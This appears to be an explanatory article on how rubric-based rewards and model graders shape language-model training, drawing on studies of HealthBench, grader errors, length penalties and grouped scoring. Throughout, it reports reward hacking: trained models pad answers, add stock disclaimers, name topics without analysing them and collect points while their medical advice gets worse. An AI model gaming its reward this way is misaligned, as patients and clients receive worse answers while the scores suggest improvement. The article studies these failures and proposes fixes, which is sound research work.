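On HealthBench, too, the model met more presence criteria after training (up 8.7 points) and about as many absence criteria as before.

Some of this improvement is real. Half the rubric weight is on specific facts, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the trained model stated more of them, so a reader who needed one was more likely to find it. But a criterion that checks whether a true statement is present does not penalize a false one elsewhere in the answer.

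The trained model may simply have been writing more, so the researchers checked whether longer answers met more criteria across eight stages of training. They compared only answers to the same question, because hard questions lead to both fewer met criteria and more errors, which would hide the pattern. Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their question also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). Absence criteria had no such link with length.

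In these correlations, the model made more claims and more errors as the presence score rose, but the share of claims that were wrong did not rise. The extra errors still matter to a patient if one of them is a wrong dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues say these findings are correlational. Training raised the presence score, length and number of errors together, but the experiment did not vary the mix of criteria to test whether it was the cause.

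### How an answer collects points without the substance

The breakdown suggests several routes to empty compliance. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only on medicine and science, so the legal examples here are invented.

A model can meet a criterion by mentioning a topic without analyzing it. Suppose a criterion for the merger memo reads "addresses the supplier's right to terminate". A memo could meet it with the sentence "The board should also consider the supplier's termination rights", which leaves the board to answer the question it asked.

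Disclaimers rose more than any other kind of criterion, by almost 35 points. That makes sense, because one stock sentence about seeing a doctor fits nearly every medical question. A legal memo might similarly end with "This memo is not a substitute for legal advice on your specific situation", even though the client commissioned it to provide that advice. The lawyer who wrote the criterion may have wanted the memo to identify the contracts nobody had been able to review.

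Formatting can look like analysis. For example, a criterion might require the memo to address each of eight contracts separately. A model could produce a neat table with a row for each contract and "Review recommended" in every row. The evidence that models do this is weaker, though. Scores on style criteria rose by less than six points, perhaps because the untrained model already met more than half of them.

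Making more claims is probably the most effective way to raise a score, because rubrics give so much weight to specific facts. A model that does not know which facts are on the rubric can state every fact that might be. In the *PRBench* question about the man who filmed a police officer, citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* earns ten points. An answer that cited every appeals decision on recording the police would be sure to include *Glik*. It might lose points for citing *State v. Gerring*, which the rubric lists as a fault, but it would lose none for an irrelevant case that the rubric does not mention.

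### How far to trust the rubric-free graders

The claim that the answers got worse rests on scores from three models, which were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Many doctors would agree with that ranking. But the instruction describes almost exactly the fault that training had produced, so it may have made the result more lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once and did not have doctors compare whole answers.

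Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same small model and medical questions but a different training grader. After training, the model's answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. The share of presence criteria it met rose by 15.0 points, while the share of absence criteria it met fell by 3.2 points. It won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. GPT-5.4 judged those comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, so it remains unclear whether the result depends on those instructions.

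Another of Ryu and colleagues' results suggests that the grader's instructions matter a lot. They had some of the variant models judged again under instructions from a different paper. One variant, whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters, won 14.3% of medical comparisons against the untrained model under the original instructions and 65.2% under the new ones. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the standard rubric-trained model did under the new instructions. It would be surprising if doctors preferred 9,000-character answers with more errors, but the size of the reversal clearly depends on what graders are told to value. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some independent evidence that answers get worse, since it found a loss on physician-written criteria without using a holistic grader.

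### Giving faults more weight

If rubrics put too little weight on faults, the natural fix is to increase that weight. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed this as a next step, and Ryu and colleagues tried it, along with some alternatives. In the medical results below, the win rate is measured against the untrained model under the original instructions.

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Mean length (characters) | Win rate |
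| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage and precision together | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Giving the absence criteria more weight barely helped. This counts against the simplest reading of the 90-to-9 split, that the weights alone caused the problem. A heavier penalty still applies only to faults the rubric lists.

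The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They covered faults the rubric didn't list, but they barely helped either. One likely reason is that a long answer fails the first criterion with one unnecessary sentence and the second with one error, so further faults don't lower its score. When Ryu and colleagues had the grader apply both tests to each sentence separately and included the results in the reward, the win rate rose to 44.0%.

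Their preferred method treats the usual rubric score as *recall*, the share of the wanted content that the answer covers. They add *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that covers 80% of the criteria but has only 20% useful sentences scores 0.32, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. An answer with 60% on both measures scores 0.6. Padding therefore lowers the score even when no criterion mentions it.

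The grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary.

The results are good, and because only the reward changed, they are better evidence about causes than the earlier correlations. They suggest that rewarding coverage without penalizing useless or false sentences produces much of the damage. But the method uses the rubric to define "necessary". If a lawyer spots a tax problem that the rubric's author overlooked, the sentence about it matches no criterion and counts against the memo, whereas a standard rubric would ignore it. That is a real drawback for professional work, where noticing problems nobody asked about is part of the job.

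### Penalizing length

A simpler remedy is to deduct points for long answers, as OpenAI, which created HealthBench, now does when it reports scores. The original HealthBench has 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. That version's scoring did not account for length, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points and lost points only for faults the criteria listed.

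OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that long answers can raise scores without being more useful. It adjusts them as follows:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - p \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

$L$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $p$ is a penalty on the 100-point scale. The value of $p$ is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built around questions from clinicians. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gains points. The models' prompts contain no details of the penalty.

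Adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2 and GPT-5 had 63.1. But GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5, and after adjustment GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 points below GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and slightly above it afterwards, because its answers were shorter.

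The same formula casts doubt on some of the apparent progress in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. During the medical run with the strong grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. At OpenAI's rate, the gain of 9.6 points would shrink to about 1.4. OpenAI uses that rate for far more capable models, so it may be too harsh here, but the model clearly got a lot of credit in the raw score for writing more.

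*InclusionMed* (2026), a medical index published in November, also uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional in its comparison of 22 models. It leaves out the original HealthBench because the eight models tested on it scored too close together to tell apart. OpenAI likewise recommends the newer test for leading models.

A length penalty deducts as much for a paragraph of padding as for one of the same length that warns of a dangerous drug interaction. It also still allows a good deal of padding. If a HealthBench rubric has 11 equally weighted presence criteria, each is worth about 9 points out of 100, so a model could write some 1,500 extra characters to meet one more criterion without lowering its score. An empty answer would gain about 12 points from the penalty formula if OpenAI applied it without a limit.

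The right length also depends on the task. Two thousand characters, or about 300 words, is reasonable for a reply to a doctor's question. A memo on change-of-control clauses in eight contracts needs far more, so a benchmark that started penalizing length at 2,000 characters would penalize every competent answer. Choosing a higher threshold would require knowing how long a good memo on that particular deal should be.

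Shortening an answer does not make it right, either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training made answers roughly four times as long, but shorter answers did not fix the loss in quality. If a memo wrongly says, in a single line, that a merger does not require a supplier's consent, the client could lose the contract with that supplier.

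## How graders credit work that does not meet the criterion

Even when a rubric has the right criteria, the score is wrong if the grader misapplies them. In training, generous mistakes do the most damage because they reinforce answers that don't meet the criterion. Harsh mistakes can slow the model's learning, but they don't reward it for leaving something out.

### How a model grader marks a criterion

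Mahmoud and colleagues gave all their graders the same instructions, which asked for a short explanation with each mark. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets every part, but the answer doesn't have to cover every item listed after "such as", "for example" or "including".

A lawyer who writes criteria might not anticipate the effect of that exception. For example, a criterion might read "identifies the contracts that require consent, including the main supply agreement". The lawyer probably added the last phrase because the supply agreement matters most. Under these instructions, a grader could pass a memo that names two minor contracts and omits the supply agreement.

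Mahmoud and colleagues tried seven possible training graders, and by the panel's marks every one was too generous more often than too harsh. The agreement rates given earlier for the weak and strong graders don't show this. In medicine, the weak grader gave credit against the panel's majority on 10.3% of criteria and withheld it on 6.8%. In science the gap was much wider, at 19.8% and 4.4%. The strong grader's figures were 4.8% and 3.2% in medicine and 5.5% and 2.4% in science. The worst of the seven, a small Qwen model, wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria.

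Averages like these also depend on how many of the criteria are easy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 criteria on which graders had disagreed, all from tests of how well models follow instructions. Four models marked each criterion, then looked again more closely. If they agreed the second time, the criterion went into an easy set. If not, two more models reviewed the arguments, and the criterion went into a hard set if those two agreed.

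GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a grader, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. The measure averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would score about 50%. On the hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. Some of the labels are doubtful, since human annotators agreed with only 85% of those they checked. Still, a grader can evidently do well on average and barely beat guessing on the disputed criteria. Those criteria probably matter most in training, because a model can gain points most easily where its answer already comes close.

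Pan and colleagues also found that graders did better when they marked one criterion at a time rather than a whole checklist. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) offers a possible reason: models tend to give an answer similar scores on different criteria even when it is clearly weaker on some. The benefit isn't always large, though. When Mahmoud and colleagues had graders mark medical criteria separately, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

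### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of the training progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer the same 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. They picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three members of the reference panel reject:

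$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i\, n_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $n_i$ is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it, and $r_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the training grader newly credits a merger memo with the consent steps (two points), the notice deadline (one) and the disclaimer (one), and all three panel members reject the consent steps. The exploitation rate is 2/4, or 50%. If one panel member accepted the consent steps, the rate would be zero.

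| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader run in medicine, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel thought the answer had not met. In science, most of the new credit was already wrong at the first check. The strong grader did much better, but about a fifth of its new credit was still wrong.

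The rate can rise even if the model gains undeserved points no faster than before, because few of its new credits are genuine once it stops improving. This seems to explain part of the rise here. By the panel's marks, the answers in the weak medical run earned 25% of the available points before training, 38% at step 250 and 36% at step 450. The training grader's score peaked only at or near the end, so a developer watching it would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

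Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only when the panel unanimously rejects it. This assumes that the unanimous rejections are right. But those rejections matched the experts' marks no better than individual panel members did, so some of the credits counted as wrong were probably deserved.

HealthBench provides a check independent of the panel and the training rubrics. The model trained under the weak grader peaked there at 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Under the strong grader, the score stayed close to its peak until the end. The problem also occurs in larger models. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with models two and four times as large, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher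 scores.

### Three ways to pass an unmet criterion

The training graders wrongly credited 53,447 criteria across the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training grader was wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types of error, and a smaller model sorted the cases into these types. The legal examples below are invented.

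| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the memo contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "States that the supplier must consent in writing and that the company must ask 30 days before closing" | The need for written consent, but no time limit |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Concludes that the merger triggers the clause" | Instructions for requesting consent, but no conclusion |
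| Matches only the topic | 29.4% | "Explains that the supplier has 60 days to terminate" | A general paragraph on termination rights |

In nearly all the errors with compound criteria, the work was missing half of what the criterion required, as in the example. Lists that were too short, such as two contracts where the criterion required three, made up only about 3% of all cases. The graders made these errors even though their instructions explicitly required every part. Apparently, a grader that finds most of what a criterion requires tends to give credit anyway.

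Implied content is harder to judge because professionals routinely infer what a document leaves unstated. If a memo tells the client to request consent before closing, most lawyers would assume its author thinks the client needs it. But Memo A described the consent process and still concluded that the merger did not trigger the clause. A grader that inferred the correct conclusion from the consent steps would have given Memo A the three points for the main question, bringing its score to ten out of ten. Requiring the grader to quote its evidence might not prevent this because, as Nagl points out, a quotation shows only that the passage exists.

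Graders may also credit a main point that lacks a required reason or qualification. For example, a criterion might require a memo to recommend delaying the closing and to explain that the supplier has not yet consented, but a grader might pass a memo that only recommends the delay. A client who doesn't know the reason could easily decide that the delay isn't worth it.

In most of the topic errors, the grader checked only that the answer discussed the right subject. In the rest, it accepted a related but different idea. For example, one clause may forbid a company to assign a contract, while another lets the supplier terminate if the company's ownership changes. A memo can discuss the first at length without telling the client about the second, and the two clauses share enough vocabulary to mislead a careless grader.

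The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading with rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but the categories overlap. For instance, a missing reason could also count as a missing part of a compound criterion. The same two models described and sorted every case, which could account for some of the similarity.

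### Grading spreadsheets, slides and other files

The graders described so far only had to read text. Agents now also deliver spreadsheets, slide decks and marked-up contracts, and a grader that never opens the file or sees only an extract may miss something important. For instance, a contract converted to plain text may no longer show which words the agent inserted and which it deleted.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in investment banking. Its test set, BankerVerifierBench, contains 24 tasks, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. They come from a collection whose tasks take a junior banker five hours on average. An AI agent did each task once. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, with 2,464 in total.

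Two practising investment bankers opened the files and independently marked every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected some other marks. Under the final marks, the agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria.

A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues score graders by F1 on the unmet criteria. F1 is the earlier formula for combining precision and recall, with $\beta = 1$. Precision here is the share of criteria marked unmet that are unmet, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as unmet. A grader that marks every criterion as met has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

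Dücker and colleagues compared their grader, Gandalf, with three existing ones. They also tried all four on a second set of 24 tasks in which agents acted as personal assistants. The table gives the share of criteria that each grader got wrong when all four ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Grader | What it examines | Banking | Personal assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf | The files, in the agent's own environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
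| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | A record of the agent's actions, but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, following a fixed procedure | 18.5% | 19.8% |

AutoRubric did almost as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks without opening any files. The record of the agent's actions contains much of what the agent wrote into the files, which is often enough to check a single number or whether a section is present. AutoRubric fell further behind when a criterion depended on how the finished file worked. It misgraded 11.8% of the criteria on calculated figures, against Gandalf's 7.0%, and 16.2% of those on accounting conventions, against 10.9%. Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files and still did worst, so access to the files does not ensure accurate grading.

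Three principles guided Gandalf's design:

- The grader is itself an agent, and decides for each criterion which files to open and what to check.
- It works in the same environment as the agent it grades, with the same software and data. It can therefore inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet, but it works on a copy and cannot change the original.
- It receives written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as which figures accountants show as negative.

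The evidence for these principles is uneven. Removing the guidance, the specialised data tools or both made no clear difference to F1, which stayed between 0.873 and 0.881. Many criteria already stated the expected figure, so the grader may have had little need for either. RewardKit, a separately developed grader that also sends an agent to inspect the files in place, matched Gandalf with three of four models and scored slightly lower with the fourth. Letting an agent open the files it needs therefore probably helps most, though no experiment tested that on its own. It was also cheaper than extracting all the text. Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.864 for about $10 a run, while Archipelago reached 0.852 for about $47.

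F1 counts wrongly credited and wrongly rejected criteria equally, so graders with similar scores can make very different mistakes. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf wrongly credited about 115 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 111 of the met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, its F1 was similar, at 0.849, but it wrongly credited only about 22 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 266 met ones. A developer worried about reward hacking might prefer the harsher version, but a benchmark built on it would make good agents look worse than they are. Dücker and colleagues did not train any models, so it is unclear which version would produce the better agent.

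### Length and other biases

A grader with length bias gives long answers credit they have not earned. This bias is hard to measure because longer answers often do meet more criteria. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical grading, compared answers to the same question marked by the same grader. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and also got a higher rubric score. In simulated conversations, the gain was as large as three places. Some of the longer answers in the study were presumably better.

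*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), a paper on AI safeguards, suggests how the bias toward longer answers arises. Its grader made the same topic-matching error, crediting keywords liberally even when they appeared in the wrong context, and a longer answer has more chances to contain the right keyword. In a legal memo, a long section of background law could therefore earn points without being applied to the client's contract.

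Other studies found little or no length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models marked exam answers against a rubric and an official answer and did not favor longer ones. Without the rubric, their scores rose and they began to disagree with each other. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models differed from human markers mainly in how strict they were, and that one model's scores followed length less closely than the humans' scores did. (People who mark law exams also tend to give longer answers higher grades, according to research that Nagl cites.)

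The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that graders rely on length when they have little else to judge by. If the official answer is "60 days from notice", a grader can look for exactly that. With a criterion such as "discusses the termination risk in adequate depth", the grader has to guess, and a three-page answer looks deeper than a one-page answer. Exam questions usually come with an official answer, but most clients' questions don't, so the reassuring results from exams may not carry over to legal practice.

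Model graders have other biases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, describes research in which graders favored answers from their own model family, even on fully objective criteria, and marked wrong answers as satisfactory at rates of up to 50%. It also describes scores that shifted with the order of rubric items. Nagl adds that text inside an answer can sway the model that grades it.

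### Why a second grader may not help

Adding a second grader from a different company helps catch the first grader's mistakes only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on 5,003 marks that also had human labels. It compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each possible mark, with no explanation. These designs differ so much that one might expect their errors to differ too.

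Using other graders mostly failed to correct wrong marks in a study by Rao and Callison-Burch. They examined 84 wrong marks that the grader Jev had given with confidence, all on criteria with several levels, such as essay quality from 1 to 5. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's. More expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time. Taking the median mark from a group of graders was not reliably more accurate than using the best single grader.

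But many of these marks may not have been clear mistakes. Of the 84 items, 72 had several human raters, who disagreed with each other on 62. The models' marks may have reflected one reasonable view and the human average another. The tests covered essays, dialogues and general answers, not legal or financial work.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. The three members' unanimous verdict could reflect a shared misunderstanding, as the researchers acknowledge.

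### A disputed citation in a Thai bar exam

Disagreement among human graders about a legal answer can disappear when models do the grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models each marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official answer and the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation.

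Under the regulation, an answer's score depends on both its result and the quality of its reasoning. According to the translation in *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, an answer with the right result gets 0 or 1 point out of ten if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. An answer with the wrong result but good reasoning gets 2 to 4, which is more than a right result with unusable reasoning gets.

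Part of one question asked whether a seller could demand the price of some refrigerators from a company. The official answer was yes, because of an exception for people who act in good faith, in section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. Three candidates reached the right result but never cited that section. Nothing in the regulation settles whether such an omission makes the reasoning unusable or only somewhat weaker. The examiners and three of the leading models gave these marks:

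| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A thought that reasoning without the decisive provision was worth almost nothing. Examiners B and C gave substantial credit because they thought the candidates had largely dealt with the issue without naming the section. Both readings fit the regulation. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5, in or near the range that B and C used, and three more gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, giving two answers 0.5 and 1, but it gave the third 5.5.

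In their explanations for all three answers, the three leading models all pointed out that section 1023/1 was missing, but they still gave each answer at least 5.5. GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly noted that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then called it good because the result was correct, and gave 7.5 or 8. Grading legal work this way would favor a memo that reaches the right conclusion for reasons that would not survive a challenge.

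Common measures of reliability make the models look better than the examiners here. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three leading models scored 0.77 across all 15 answers and the examiners scored 0.36. Without the three answers on which qualified lawyers had a real disagreement, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73, so those three answers accounted for nearly all of the models' apparent advantage.

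Benchmark developers often choose the grading model that agrees best with a panel of experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this builds the majority's reading into the benchmark, since a model that marked like the dissenting examiner would agree less with the panel's average and would not be chosen. Choosing a model this way also tends to hide the disagreement from people who use the scores. A law firm might well want to know that one examiner in three would have failed the answer.

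The study covers only three disputed answers, and its "majority" is two examiners against one. If two of the three had read the regulation as A did, the same marks from the models would have looked far too generous.

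## How adding up points hides a missed decision

Memo A gave the client the wrong answer about the merger, but even a perfect grader would have ranked it above Memo B. The cause was *additive scoring*, in which points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another.

Additive scoring also affects what a model learns in training. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$, which has weight $w_i$. If all the weights are positive, the expected score is

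$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by ten percentage points therefore adds the same amount however hard the criterion is to meet. The merger rubric gives three points for the correct conclusion and three for quoting the clause. Copying a clause is easy, but working out whether the merger triggers it takes legal reasoning that the model may not do reliably. Improving either by the same amount earns the same reward, so training will tend to produce the easier improvement.

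*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about medicine, where a correct decision on emergency care may earn no more points than a reminder to stay hydrated. The researchers say this describes what the reward favors but does not prove what training will do.

Some graders score each criterion with a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so equally weighted criteria may still add different amounts to the reward. Suppose a grader gives 0.95 when a disclaimer is present and 0.05 when it is missing, but scores conclusions with less confidence, giving 0.6 for a right one and 0.4 for a wrong one. Adding the disclaimer then raises the sum by 0.9, while correcting the conclusion raises it by only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that this imbalance can occur even when the grader correctly separates met from unmet criteria.

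### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the argument by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had also used. The reward was the usual weighted sum. The paper averages results over three copies trained from different random seeds.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and developers usually publish this figure. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers held out from training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person asking, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

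Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training and checked it every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first check, with 250 steps left.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion required an emergency referral without wordiness or indirectness that might distract the parent from getting help.

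A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the appropriateness marks, not doctors. On about 29,500 marks that physicians had also made, it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a measure that balances met and unmet criteria). GPT-5.6-luna, a grader from another company, gave lower scores throughout, but they showed a similar fall, from 33.7 to 14.4. With a grader from the same family as the training grader, the fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8, and the gain in coverage was larger. A developer who checked the results with such a grader would have missed most of the decline in appropriateness.

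### What the reward favored before training

The researchers also checked whether the incentive existed before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table shows the changes in points out of 100. In the "grouped" column, the original criteria earned credit only in groups. The last column is for ProRubric, the researchers' own method.

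| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording moved every reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Deleting the most important advice lowered the additive reward by no more than that, while naming one more item raised it by over seven points. A model could therefore drop the advice, mention an extra item and still gain about six points.

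Grouping removed the points for naming an item, but neither alternative penalized the deleted advice much. Even under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the score by only 2.2 points, a surprisingly small penalty for a method meant to protect the main decision.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Conjunctive grouping* gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the score is

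$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. If any $q_i$ is 0, the product is 0 and the group earns no points.

Suppose the model meets each criterion independently of the others. The probability of completing a group is then the product of its $p_i$, and the effect of a small improvement on criterion $i$ is

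$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Each criterion is now worth more when the model is likely to meet the others in its group. Suppose the merger memo's conclusion and quoted clause form one group worth six points out of ten, and the model quotes the clause 90% of the time but reaches the right conclusion only 40% of the time. Raising the conclusion rate by one percentage point adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 points out of 100 to the expected score, while raising the clause rate by the same amount adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Under the sum, either improvement would add 0.3, so grouping increases the reward for improving on the conclusion, which is the harder criterion.

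With the consent steps and notice deadline in a second group, the two memos change places:

| Group | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct conclusion, clause quoted | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Consent steps, notice deadline | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Disclaimer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Grouped total** | **10** | **4** | **6** |
| Additive total | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| All criteria met? | | No | No |

The reversal depends on how the author groups the criteria. A lawyer might reasonably group the conclusion with the consent steps and the deadline, since a client needs all three to act. Neither memo would then earn those six points. Memo A would keep four points, for the clause and the disclaimer, and Memo B would keep three, so the dangerous memo would again score higher.

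*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes another way to handle criteria that depend on one another, by graphing the dependencies for each question. In the merger rubric, the consent steps could depend on the conclusion, so that Memo A would earn nothing for explaining a consent process it had called unnecessary. A memo that reached the right conclusion and explained the consent steps but omitted the deadline would keep its two points for the steps, which it would lose under the grouping in the table. But the method requires someone to work out all the dependencies correctly.

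### Failure clauses

Grouping can enforce only what the criteria cover. If no criterion forbids a needless test or a referral on page nine, neither will lower the answer's score. ProRubric therefore adds a *failure clause* to each group, which names a condition under which the group earns no points, whatever else the answer contains.

A language model prepares the groups once, before training. It sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each as a short paragraph and ends it with the failure clause. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

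- *Emergency recognition* (59 points) fails if the answer treats the situation as non-urgent, for example.
- *Possible causes* (118 points) fails if the answer lists only harmless explanations or states one definite diagnosis.
- *Expected tests* (36 points) fails if the answer leaves out scans of both painful regions.
- *Clear communication* (20 points) fails if the answer uses unexplained jargon.

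The points from these groups are still added together, so passing some groups can make up for failing another. An answer that failed emergency recognition and passed the other three would earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer also fails the emergency group if it doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking. Without that instruction, it would earn nothing for correctly sending the patient to the hospital at once, which is the most important advice.

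The product formula also idealizes what happens in training, where the grader reads the whole paragraph and returns one verdict for the group. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders often credited compound criteria that an answer had only partly met, and a group of eight criteria is a very large compound criterion. Grading each criterion separately and multiplying the marks in software would avoid this, but would take more verdicts.

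### Which changes helped

The researchers trained the 4B model under many variants of the reward, with three seeds for each of these:

| Reward or setting | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
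| Additive, moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
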